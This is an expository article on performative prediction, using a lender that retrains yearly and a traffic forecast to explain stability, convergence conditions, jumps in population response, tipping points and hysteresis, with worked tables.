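# Performative prediction when responses jump: thresholds, tipping points and the guarantees that survive

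## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. A traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A video site shows a viewer a clip prominently because its model gives the clip a high score, and the prominent placement makes the viewer more likely to click. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that carries out an act by being spoken, such as "I apologize".

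Most of the theory concerns people who respond gradually, so that a slightly different model leads to slightly different behaviour. But many responses change abruptly at a threshold. For example, a lender either approves or refuses an applicant, and a depositor either leaves money in the bank or withdraws it.

### A lender that retrains every year

A lender might score each applicant's risk of default, approve those who score below a cutoff, and charge the riskier of these borrowers more interest. Every January, it would fit a new model to the past year's loans. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field when it first appeared in 2020, opens with a similar bank. A high predicted risk leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add the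 cutoff and a second effect: applicants may change their payment habits to get a better score. They suggest the lender could perhaps deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate, but they regard the change in habits as harder to fix.

Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and let z be one data point, in this case an applicant's financial details and whether they eventually repay or default. The *distribution map* assigns to each model θ the distribution of data that results from deploying it, written D(θ). For the lender, D(θ) describes the loan book after a year under model θ. The definition covers any way the model affects the data, including through interest rates and changed habits. It assumes that the data depend only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were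 the first one anybody had deployed.

*Retraining* means fitting the best model to the data that the last model produced. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ does on data point z, and let E denote the average. Then

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θₜ).

The papers call this repeated risk minimisation. The old model θₜ determines the data, and the lender fits a new θ to those data as though deploying it would not change them.

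They will not stay put, so the lender should care about a model's average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. This is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that. It also yields two separate ideas of a good model. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data it brings about:

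θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z comes from D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises PR(θ).

The lender can check stability with its own records by collecting a year of data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to certify because the lender must compare its model with ones it has never deployed, each judged on the loan book that would have resulted from its use.

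### Four rounds of retraining

Suppose the lender's model is a single number θ, its forecast of the average loss in cents per dollar lent. The lender charges higher interest rates when the forecast is higher, and higher rates push some borrowers into default. Actual losses therefore have mean a + Lθ, where a is the mean loss when the forecast is zero and L is the increase in mean loss for each cent added to the forecast. The spread of losses around the mean does not depend on θ. The lender measures error by the squared difference between the forecast and the actual loss.

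Under squared error the best single forecast is the mean, so retraining replaces θ with

θ′ = a + Lθ.

A stable forecast satisfies θ = a + Lθ, so θ = a/(1 − L). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that value by L. The table shows three versions of the lender, each starting from a forecast of zero.

| Forecast after | a = 4, L = 0.5 | a = 12, L = −0.5 | a = 4, L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
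| Round 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Round 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Stable forecast, a/(1 − L) | 8 | 8 | −8 |

With L = 0.5, the lender first observes a loss of 4 cents, charges for it, and then loses 6. Its analysts would probably mistake the extra 2 cents for a change in the economy, for which the usual remedy is to retrain. Retraining works here because the gap between forecast and loss halves each year, and the forecast settles at 8 cents.

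A negative L describes a self-negating forecast. For example, a bad forecast might prompt the lender to call struggling borrowers early, which reduces losses. The forecast then alternately overshoots and undershoots the stable value, but still settles. With L = 1.5, each extra cent of forecast loss adds 1.5 cents of actual loss, so retraining moves the forecast further from the stable value. That value is negative, so it makes no sense as a forecast of default losses anyway. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the convergent case for models with many parameters, provided that a given change in the model shifts the data little enough.

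In this example the stable forecast is also optimal. If s² is the variance of losses, the performative risk is s² + (a − (1 − L)θ)², which is smallest at θ = a/(1 − L). This agreement depends on the forecast moving only the mean. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example in which the stable and optimal models differ. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the model forecasts the outcome 1 with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε sets how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

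When μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model is θ = 0.25. For the group with X = +1, it forecasts 75%, which matches the true rate. The optimal model is θ = 0.33, and for the same group it forecasts 83% when the true rate is 77%. The optimal model is overconfident, but its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its more extreme forecasts move outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that retrained from the optimal model would move first to θ = 0.27 and eventually back to 0.25.

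There are two ways to achieve low performative risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the data as they are, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. Performative risk doesn't measure whether steering leaves people better off. For example, borrowers who are certain to default are as easy to predict as borrowers who are certain to repay.

### Earlier work on forecasts that alter events

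Social scientists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would itself change economic activity. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the best-known illustration, an imaginary solvent bank that fails because its depositors come to believe a rumour that it is failing. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. In a footnote, he described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it does not come true. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and, separately, Herbert Simon reached a more optimistic conclusion than Morgenstern's. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and Simon studied election polls,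 and both papers showed that a forecaster can in principle publish a prediction that changes events and still comes true. Perdomo and colleagues brought the question to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person and the response can alter people's features as well as their outcomes.

The 1954 argument assumes that the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, which thresholds can violate. Suppose the outcome y is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let y = R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ. A prediction comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which happens where the graph of R meets the diagonal of the unit square. The graph lies on or above the diagonal at ŷ = 0 and on or below it at ŷ = 1. A continuous curve cannot get from one side to the other without meeting the diagonal, so a correct public prediction exists.

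Even when a correct prediction exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never find the right number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that continuity is unnecessary when predictions affect outcomes but not features. If the forecaster can choose predictions at random, they can efficiently find a rule whose predictions match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. The same paper gives an example in which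 a rule meets this standard perfectly but explains none of the variation in outcomes. For a forecaster who must publish one definite number, a jump in R can still rule out any correct prediction.

### Jumps, steep responses and multiple outcomes

Writers on sudden change tend to call every kind of it "tipping". van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?*, trace the term to studies of American cities in the 1950s, where it described the conditions under which white residents rapidly left a neighbourhood. They favour a broad definition that covers any case in which self-reinforcing change drives a system to a new state. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, define it as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object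 that the label oversimplifies the varied dynamics of natural and human systems. The objection is fair for a lender that retrains its model, because the term covers three situations with different consequences.

**A jump in the response.** Suppose losses average 4 cents as long as the forecast is below 6. At 6 the interest rate passes what a rival charges, the most reliable borrowers leave together, and losses average 7. An arbitrarily small change in the model, from just under 6 to 6, then causes a sizeable change in the data. The jump alone does not determine what can happen next:

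- With the threshold at 6, forecasts of 4 and 7 are both stable.
- With the threshold at 9, only 4 is stable, since a forecast of 7 would no longer drive anyone away.
- If losses instead fall from 7 to 4 at a forecast of 6, say because the lender then starts a rescue programme, no forecast is stable. Losses of 7 follow any forecast below 6, and losses of 4 follow any forecast of 6 or more.

Perdomo and colleagues give the last case in its barest form, with an outcome of 1 whenever θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise.

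**A continuous but steep response.** The same fall from 7 to 4 could instead happen gradually, as the forecast rises from 5.9 to 6.1. Borrowers who each switch abruptly, but at slightly different rates, would produce a curve like this. A lender that had tried only forecasts of 5 and 7 could not tell this curve from the jump. The 1954 argument applies again, though, so a stable forecast exists, at about 5.97. Retraining is unlikely to find it, because the curve falls by 15 cents for each cent the forecast rises, and a small error therefore grows fifteenfold in one round.

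**Several possible outcomes.** In the version where losses rise at 6, a lender that starts with a forecast of 5 ends at 4, and one that starts at 6.5 ends at 7, even though the borrowers, the rival and the model class are the same. This can also happen without a jump. If losses climb continuously from 4 to 7 between forecasts of 5.9 and 6.1, both forecasts remain stable. There is also a third stable forecast between them, at about 6.04, but retraining moves away from it after even the slightest error.

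*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference between a steep response and multiple outcomes with two kinds of lake. One responds strongly near some critical nutrient level but has a single equilibrium at every level. The other has a response curve that folds back on itself, so that clear water and murky water are both possible at the same nutrient level. The paper's minimal model is dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where x is something unwanted such as murkiness, a is the inflow that promotes it, b is its rate of decay and r·f(x) is the feedback. Several stable states can occur only if the feedback is somewhere steeper than b. If the lender's response is continuous, the matching condition is that losses somewhere rise by more than one cent per forecast cent. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a steep climb around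 a forecast of 9 would leave 4 as the only stable forecast.

Multiple outcomes bring *hysteresis*, in which undoing the cause does not undo the change. Suppose the base loss a varies with the economy, and reliable borrowers leave once the forecast reaches 6 cents, adding 3 cents to the loss. The low outcome, a, exists while a is below 6, and the high outcome, a + 3, exists while a is at least 3. If a recession raises a from 4 to 6, the low outcome disappears and the forecast climbs to 9. When the economy recovers and a returns to 4, the forecast falls only to 7. The lender gets back to the low outcome only if a falls below 3. The value a = 6 is a *tipping point* in the strict sense, a condition at which the system's current outcome ceases to exist. Scheffer and colleagues report the same pattern in the Dutch Lake Veluwe, where the water cleared again only after nutrients fell well below the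 level at which the plants had collapsed.

A lender can also move from the low outcome to the high one with no change in the economy. At a = 4, one faulty dataset that yields a forecast of 6.5 is enough. This is a change in the state itself, which van Nes and colleagues distinguish from a change in conditions, and it involves no tipping point in the strict sense.

In all of these cases, the past affects the data only through the lender's current forecast, so a distribution map can describe them. Real borrowers may not behave this way. If those who left at a forecast of 6 stay away when it drops back to 5, the same model produces different data before and after they leave, and no single D(θ) is correct for both. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat such cases with an extension they call stateful performative prediction, in which the data depend on earlier conditions as well as on the current model.

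## What the smoothness assumption says and why retraining needs it

In the lender example, only the mean of the data changes, but in other cases the data may change in any way. To prove that retraining converges in general, Perdomo and colleagues need a measure of how far the data move and a limit on that movement relative to the change in the model.

### Measuring how far the data move

The smoothness assumption uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, to measure how far apart two distributions are. Picture each distribution as one unit of earth spread over the possible data points. To turn P into Q, you move earth from some points to others, and you multiply the weight of each load by the distance it travels. W₁(P, Q) is the smallest total that any plan for moving the earth can achieve. If a lender loses 1 cent more on every borrower, the distance between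 the old and new distributions of losses is 1 cent. The distance is also 1 cent if the lender loses 100 cents more on one borrower in a hundred and the other losses don't change.

A distribution map has sensitivity L if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of parameters. (Perdomo and colleagues write ε for L.) In the lender example, raising the forecast by a cent shifts the whole distribution of losses by L cents, so the sensitivity is simply the size of L, whatever its sign.

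No distribution map with a jump satisfies this condition. If average losses jump from 4 to 7 cents at a forecast of 6, even a tiny change in the model that moves the forecast across 6 shifts the data by at least 3 cents. A change of 0.01 cents gives a ratio of 300 and a change of 0.001 cents gives 3,000, so no finite L bounds the ratio. The steep but continuous rise from 4 to 7 has a finite sensitivity of 15.

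The smoothness assumption applies to the population as a whole, so individuals may still respond abruptly. If borrowers' thresholds for leaving are spread over a wide range of forecasts, a small change in the forecast drives away only a few of them, and the overall distribution changes little.

### Why each round brings models closer

The loss function also matters, because it determines how strongly the fitted model reacts to a shift in the data. Perdomo and colleagues make two assumptions about the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter.

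- *Smoothness* (β): moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. The same bound applies to moving the parameters by one unit.
- *Strong convexity* (γ): the loss curves upwards like a bowl, by at least γ everywhere. At a distance d from the bottom of the bowl, the gradient is therefore at least γd.

For the squared error (y − θ)², the gradient is 2(θ − y), so β and γ both equal 2.

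Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data collected after θ is deployed. The proof compares G(θ) with G(θ′) for any two models θ and θ′.

1. By the sensitivity condition, the two data distributions are at most L‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. Each unit of earth changes the gradient by at most β for each unit of distance it travels. So at any fixed model, the average gradients on the two distributions differ by at most βL‖θ − θ′‖.
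3. G(θ′) is the best fit to D(θ′), so the average gradient there is zero on D(θ′). On D(θ), the average gradient at that same model is therefore at most βL‖θ − θ′‖.
4. The best fit to D(θ) is G(θ). Because of the curvature, the average gradient on D(θ) at G(θ′) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

Steps 3 and 4 bound the same gradient from above and below, so γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ βL‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives

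‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = Lβ/γ.

The proof by Perdomo and colleagues also covers parameters restricted to a limited range, where the best fit may lie on the boundary and have a non-zero gradient. The feedback strength ρ has no units, whereas L by itself depends on the units in which the lender records its data and parameters.

If ρ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Two different stable models therefore cannot exist, because retraining would leave both in place and also have to bring them closer. A stable model does exist, by a standard result called Banach's fixed-point theorem. Each change in the model is at most ρ times as large as the one before, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the sequence settles. Setting θ′ to the stable model and repeating the inequality t times gives

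‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Convergence becomes very slow as ρ nears 1. At ρ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a hundredfold cut in the error after 7 rounds. At 0.95 it takes 90 rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 459. A lender that retrains every January would need 90 years to complete 90 rounds, and the economy will change during that time.

These figures also assume unlimited data in every round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require ρ below ½ and guarantee only that the model comes within a chosen distance δ of the stable one and stays there. The data needed per round grows roughly as 1/(Lδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ten dimensions, halving δ multiplies the data needed by about a thousand. Feedback also compounds sampling error. If each round adds an error of at most e, the model can end up as far as e/(1 − ρ) from the stable one, which is 2e at ρ =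 0.5 and 20e at ρ = 0.95.

Retraining can still succeed when ρ is above 1, because L is the largest ratio anywhere, including among models that the lender will never deploy. In the version of the example where reliable borrowers leave at a forecast of 9, L is infinite, yet a lender that starts at zero moves to 4 in one round and stays there.

### What happens without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that the guarantee fails if any one of the assumptions is missing.

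If the loss has no curvature, a tiny shift in the data can reverse the model completely. In one example, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y = Lθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so its minimum is at −1 when y is positive and at 1 when y is negative. A starting model of θ = 0.01 produces a slightly positive outcome, so retraining gives −1, then 1, and alternates forever, for any L above zero. The outcome responds smoothly to the model here, and the jump comes from the fitting. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, weak curvature usually just makes training slower. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² to the loss fixes the problem. The best fit becomes −(βL/γ)θ, which shrinks towards zero with repeated retraining whenever ρ = βL/γ is below 1, but the learner is now minimising a different loss.

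Curvature alone does not guarantee that retraining converges if the gradient can change abruptly. A counterexample is the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², which has a kink where yθ = −1. As before, y = Lθ, here with L = 0.1 and a very large C. A model of θ = 2 produces y = 0.2. Because C is large, the best fit to that y has yθ = −1, so θ = −5. That model produces y = −0.5, for which the best fit is θ = 2. Retraining therefore alternates between 2 and −5. A smaller L makes the swing wider, since the lower value is −1/(2L).

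The third counterexample keeps the smooth, curved squared error, for which ρ equals L, but makes the feedback too strong. With a = 4 and L = 1, the lender's forecasts run 4, 8, 12 and so on, and no stable forecast exists. When L is above 1, retraining diverges, as in the L = 1.5 column of the earlier table. So no condition weaker than ρ < 1 could guarantee convergence for every problem.

### Small updates instead of full retraining

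Exact retraining requires a lot of computation, so Perdomo and colleagues also study a version that takes a single gradient step after each deployment. Even with very small steps, their guarantee for this version needs the stricter condition L < γ/(β + γ), which for squared error means L below ½ instead of below 1. They left open whether this gap reflects a real difference between the two methods or only how they proved the results.

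The gap disappears for the lender's single forecast. A step of size η multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − 2η(1 − L), and for every L below 1 a small enough η makes this a contraction. Small steps therefore converge even when the forecast is strongly self-negating. At L = −1.5, full retraining overshoots further every round, while steps of size 0.1 halve the distance each time. Small steps don't help when feedback is strongly self-fulfilling, because at L = 1.5 the factor is 1 + η, which is above 1 for every step size.

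A simulation by Perdomo and colleagues also suggests that the guarantee is conservative. They took 18,357 real loan records and let simulated applicants adjust three of their ten features, with a penalty for changing them, to lower their predicted risk. Both full retraining and gradient steps converged when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. None of the response strengths they tried met the theoretical condition for gradient steps, so gradient steps converged only in cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

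In practice, a bank sees its applicants a few at a time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) analysed learners that update the model after every data point. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it, the paper compared two schedules. Under greedy deployment, the learner deploys each updated model at once. Under lazy deployment, it keeps updating the model but waits for a batch of data before deploying again. Both converge to a stable model under assumptions similar to those above, so neither result covers a response that jumps. *Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2022) studied convergence for a wider family of standard algorithms, including ones that limit the size of each gradient or use momentum-like acceleration. These methods reduce the work between deployments, but they don't make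 the population's response smoother.

### Sensitivity to predictions

Neural networks violate the curvature assumption because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing models by their predictions, since squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when the loss isn't convex in the parameters. Comparing predictions is also more realistic, because applicants react to their scores and would not notice if the lender swapped its network for another with identical outputs.

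Their condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε × (average squared difference between the predictions of f and f′).

The chi-squared divergence χ² adds up the squared differences between the two probability densities, each divided by the density under f. It is infinite if f′ produces data that never occur under f. The contraction factor is now √(Cε)·M/γ instead of ρ. M and γ are the steepest slope and the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how rare a deployed model can make any type of applicant. If the factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique set of predictions, provided that the average of any two available predictors is also available. For real networks, which lack that property, Mofakhami and colleagues prove convergence to the neighbourhood of a stable predictor under squared error if the factor is below ½.

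They also show why the earth mover's distance would not work here. In their counterexample, the model predicts (s/ε)x, where s lies between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves every applicant's feature to x = εs. The best prediction is always 3.75, so retraining replaces s with 3.75/s and can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5. When ε is small, the features barely move, but the model is so steep that its predictions change as much as they would with a larger ε.

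To show that the condition can hold, they simulate loan applicants who, if rejected, replace some of their features with those of another random applicant. The probability of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ. The theory guarantees convergence for networks only when δ is above about 0.67, and retraining a small network did converge at δ = 0.7 and 0.9. Even an applicant with a predicted risk of zero is rejected with probability δ, so the guarantee covers only lenders that reject every applicant with a probability of at least about two-thirds.

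This version rules out jumps, and it excludes some cutoffs that the original condition allows. Suppose the lender rejects everyone whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, and a new model raises all predictions by a small amount h. The decision changes for a small share of applicants, and the chi-squared divergence is proportional to that share, and so to h. But the condition limits the divergence to a multiple of h², which is far smaller when h is small. Mofakhami and colleagues note that people often react to decisions, not predictions, and leave that case to future work.

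### Sensitivity in total variation

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, but not how far. This suits conformal prediction, in which the model outputs a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the deployed model is within a distance e of the stable one, that probability is at most Le lower on the stable model's data.

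Their lending example includes a hard cutoff. Applicants with a score of at least θ get a loan, which changes their probability of default by λ. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants whose scores lie between its old and new positions, so the sensitivity is at most λB, where B is the highest density of scores. The condition therefore allows a hard cutoff as long as scores are spread out, but it doesn't allow a jump in the response. For example, if 5% of applicants have a score of exactly 0.64, moving the cutoff from 0.64 to just above it changes the decision for all of them at once.

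Total variation is also stricter than the earth mover's distance because it can be large even when every loss changes only slightly. If every borrower costs the lender exactly 4 cents and the loss then rises to 4.001 cents, the earth mover's distance is 0.001 but the total variation is 1, its maximum. Mahrous and Di Pietro infer a finite sensitivity from the fact that applicants adjust their features smoothly. A small adjustment can produce a large total variation, so this inference is valid for the earth mover's distance but valid for total variation only if the features themselves are smoothly distributed. The table compares the distances for three responses to a model change of size h.

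| Response | Earth mover's distance | Total variation | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every borrower's loss moves from 4 to 4 + h | h (allowed) | 1 (excluded) | Infinite (excluded) |
| A cutoff moves by h among widely spread scores | Proportional to h (allowed) | Proportional to h (allowed) | Proportional to h, but the limit is proportional to h² (excluded) |
| A cutoff moves past a score that many applicants share | Does not shrink with h (excluded) | Does not shrink with h (excluded) | Does not shrink with h (excluded) |

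The same paper shows how much more data a learner needs when there is feedback. Suppose default rates in two populations differ by a small amount d under every model. Their stable models then differ by d/(1 − L), so a learner has to tell the populations apart more precisely than it would without feedback. The data needed for a given accuracy grow as 1/(1 − L)². At L = 0.5 the learner needs 4 times as much data as it would without feedback, and at L = 0.9 it needs 100 times as much. When L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee the chosen coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that any outcome is possible.

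### Populations with a memory

Borrowers may take years to adjust to a new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced the stateful version of the theory for such cases in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022). They write the next data distribution as Tr(θ, Q), where Q is the current one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues report, their sensitivity condition is

W₁(Tr(θ, Q), Tr(θ′, Q′)) ≤ ε W₁(Q, Q′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖,

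and retraining then converges to a stable pair, made up of a model and a distribution that no longer change. The earlier proof shows how small ε must be for this. Two distributions that are a distance w apart produce fitted models at most (β/γ)w apart, so after another round the distributions are at most ε(1 + β/γ)w apart. Retraining contracts if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, which for squared error means ε below ½.

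A jump violates the smoothness condition even when the population responds gradually. If only a tenth of borrowers react each year, a 3-cent jump in the eventual loss appears as a 0.3-cent jump in the first year. The condition also excludes permanent departures, because it requires the difference between two populations facing the same model to shrink every round, so the effects of the population's past eventually fade.

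### Several learners at once

Lenders also affect one another's data. A borrower whom one bank charges more may default on a loan from another. To account for this, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace ρ with a matrix Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ is the most that a one-unit change in learner j's model can move learner i's next model. They calculate each entry as in the single-learner proof, by dividing the largest change in learner i's average gradient by the curvature of learner i's loss.

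Retraining converges if the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius gives the long-run factor by which a disturbance can grow or shrink per round. With one learner, it is the ratio of gradient sensitivity to curvature. Suppose a one-cent change in either of two lenders' forecasts moves both lenders' next forecasts by 0.6 cents. A lender that measured only its own feedback would find 0.6 and expect retraining to converge. But the spectral radius is 1.2, so when both forecasts rise together, the rise grows by 20% every round.

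Whether retraining converges depends on the pattern of influence as well as its strength. Suppose each 1-cent change in a large lender's forecast moves a small lender's forecast by 4 cents, while each 1-cent change in the small lender's forecast moves the large one's by only 0.1 cents. The spectral radius is about 0.63, so retraining converges. A 1-cent error by the large lender becomes a 4-cent error at the small one, then a 0.4-cent error at the large one. An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues combines all the influences into one number, which is about 4 for these two lenders, and so gives no guarantee. In simulations with 100 learners, the number of rounds needed rose sharply as the spectral radius approached 1.

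Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above 1 with noisy data in which every learning method keeps accumulating losses for a long time, even if the learners share everything they observe. They don't claim that every system above 1 behaves this way.

Their condition allows some jumps because it limits how much the average gradient changes, not how much the data change. Under squared error, that gradient depends on the data only through the mean. If the spread of losses suddenly doubled at a forecast of 6 while the mean changed smoothly, the data would jump but the lender's next forecast would not. The condition still rules out a sudden departure of reliable borrowers that raises mean losses from 4 to 7 cents.

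## What retraining does at a jump or a steep response

Suppose a traffic service publishes one number θ, its forecast probability that a certain road will jam. If θ is at most ½, drivers take the road and it jams. If θ is above ½, they go another way and the road stays clear. Write 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road, and let the service measure its error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Without the traffic, this is the field's standard example of a jump. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use it to show that a stable model need not exist. (The two papers put a forecast of exactly ½ on opposite sides of the jump, which makes no difference here.)

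Any forecast up to ½ produces jams, so retraining on the resulting data gives a forecast of 1. Any forecast above ½ keeps the road clear, so retraining gives 0. The forecasts therefore alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Each new model fits its training data perfectly but has the maximum squared error, 1, once it is deployed. Collecting more data in each round doesn't help, and retraining more often only speeds up the alternation.

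The performatively optimal forecast is ½, with an error of ¼. But a service that published ½ would see a jam every day, so retraining would move its forecast to 1 and raise its error from ¼ to 1. No single forecast is stable, though choosing at random among several can restore a kind of stability.

### Where the response curve meets the diagonal

Under the reverse response, the outcome is 0 when θ is at most ½ and 1 when it is above. Merton's imaginary bank works like this if θ is the published probability that the bank will fail and depositors withdraw once that probability passes ½. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both stable, and retraining reaches one of them in a single round. A first forecast of 0.49 leads to 0, and one of 0.51 leads to 1. Both stable forecasts have zero error, so performative risk gives no reason to prefer the one under which the bank survives.

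Both cases can be understood from the graph in the 1954 argument. Let R(θ) be the mean outcome that follows a forecast of θ. Retraining replaces θ with R(θ), so the stable forecasts are the points where the curve of R(θ) meets the diagonal. The traffic curve starts at 1, above the diagonal, and drops below it to 0 just after ½. The curve jumps across the diagonal without meeting it, so no forecast is stable. The bank's curve starts on the diagonal at 0, runs below it up to ½, jumps above it, and meets it again at 1, so both 0 and 1 are stable.

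A curve can miss the diagonal only by jumping down across it. The curve for a self-fulfilling response to a single forecast only rises, so there is always at least one stable forecast, however many jumps the curve has.

Near a crossing, a continuous curve acts like the lender's straight line, with the curve's slope there in place of L. Retraining approaches the crossing if that slope is between −1 and 1, and moves away if it is steeper.

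### Replacing the jump with a slope

Real drivers don't all change their minds at the same forecast. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability

R(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − ½)))

in the self-fulfilling version, and 1 − R(θ) in the self-negating one. This is the logistic curve, an S-shape whose steepness is k. People who each switch abruptly would produce it if their personal thresholds followed a bell-shaped distribution around ½ with a standard deviation of about 1.81/k. As k grows, the thresholds bunch together and the curve approaches the jump.

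The slope of R is kR(1 − R), which is largest at R = ½, where it equals k/4. Under squared error, the feedback strength ρ is the steepest slope, so here ρ = k/4, which passes 1 at k = 4. At k = 4 the personal thresholds still have a standard deviation of 0.45, while forecasts run only from 0 to 1, so even a quite varied population can fall outside the classical guarantee.

The table shows six rounds of retraining on either side of k = 4.

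| Round | Self-negating, k = 2 | Self-negating, k = 8 | Self-fulfilling, k = 8, high start | Self-fulfilling, k = 8, low start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At k = 8, the self-negating version settles into a cycle between about 0.02 and 0.98. The self-fulfilling version has stable forecasts at the same two values and an unstable one at ½. If both versions start from the same forecast, their forecasts in each round are the same distance from ½, but only the self-negating forecast switches sides.

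The cycle's average squared error is 0.94 per round, compared with 0.25 for a service that published ½ and never retrained. The swings widen quickly once k passes 4. At k = 4.2, where the feedback is only 5% above the limit, the forecast already swings between 0.31 and 0.69.

The classical guarantee therefore fails for a very steep response, just as it does for a jump. In the self-fulfilling version, retraining still converges even though ρ is 2, because the curve flattens towards its ends. At 0.98 its slope is only 0.17, so each round cuts a small error to about a sixth. If the forecaster considered only forecasts above 0.72, or only those below 0.28, the slope would be below 1 throughout and the proof by Perdomo and colleagues would apply. It would guarantee a unique stable forecast within each range, but would not determine which range the forecaster starts in.

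### Hysteresis without a jump

Let outside news push the outcome up or down at every forecast. In the self-fulfilling curve, this adds a constant c:

R(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − ½) − c)).

A positive c shifts the curve to the left by c/k, which is the same as lowering everybody's threshold by that amount. As c rises, the lower stable forecast and the unstable one in the middle move towards each other, until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve just touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1:

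kθ(1 − θ) = 1.

For k = 8, the solutions are θ = 0.146 and θ = 0.854. Setting R(θ) = θ and solving for c gives

c = ln(θ/(1 − θ)) − k(θ − ½),

which is +1.07 at the first solution and −1.07 at the second. The low stable forecast exists only while c is below +1.07, and the high one only while c is above −1.07. Between these tipping points, the outcome depends on the past. The next table follows a forecaster who starts at the low stable forecast and retrains until the forecast settles after each change in c.

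| c | Settled forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.98 |
| −1.0 | 0.90 |
| −1.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.02 |

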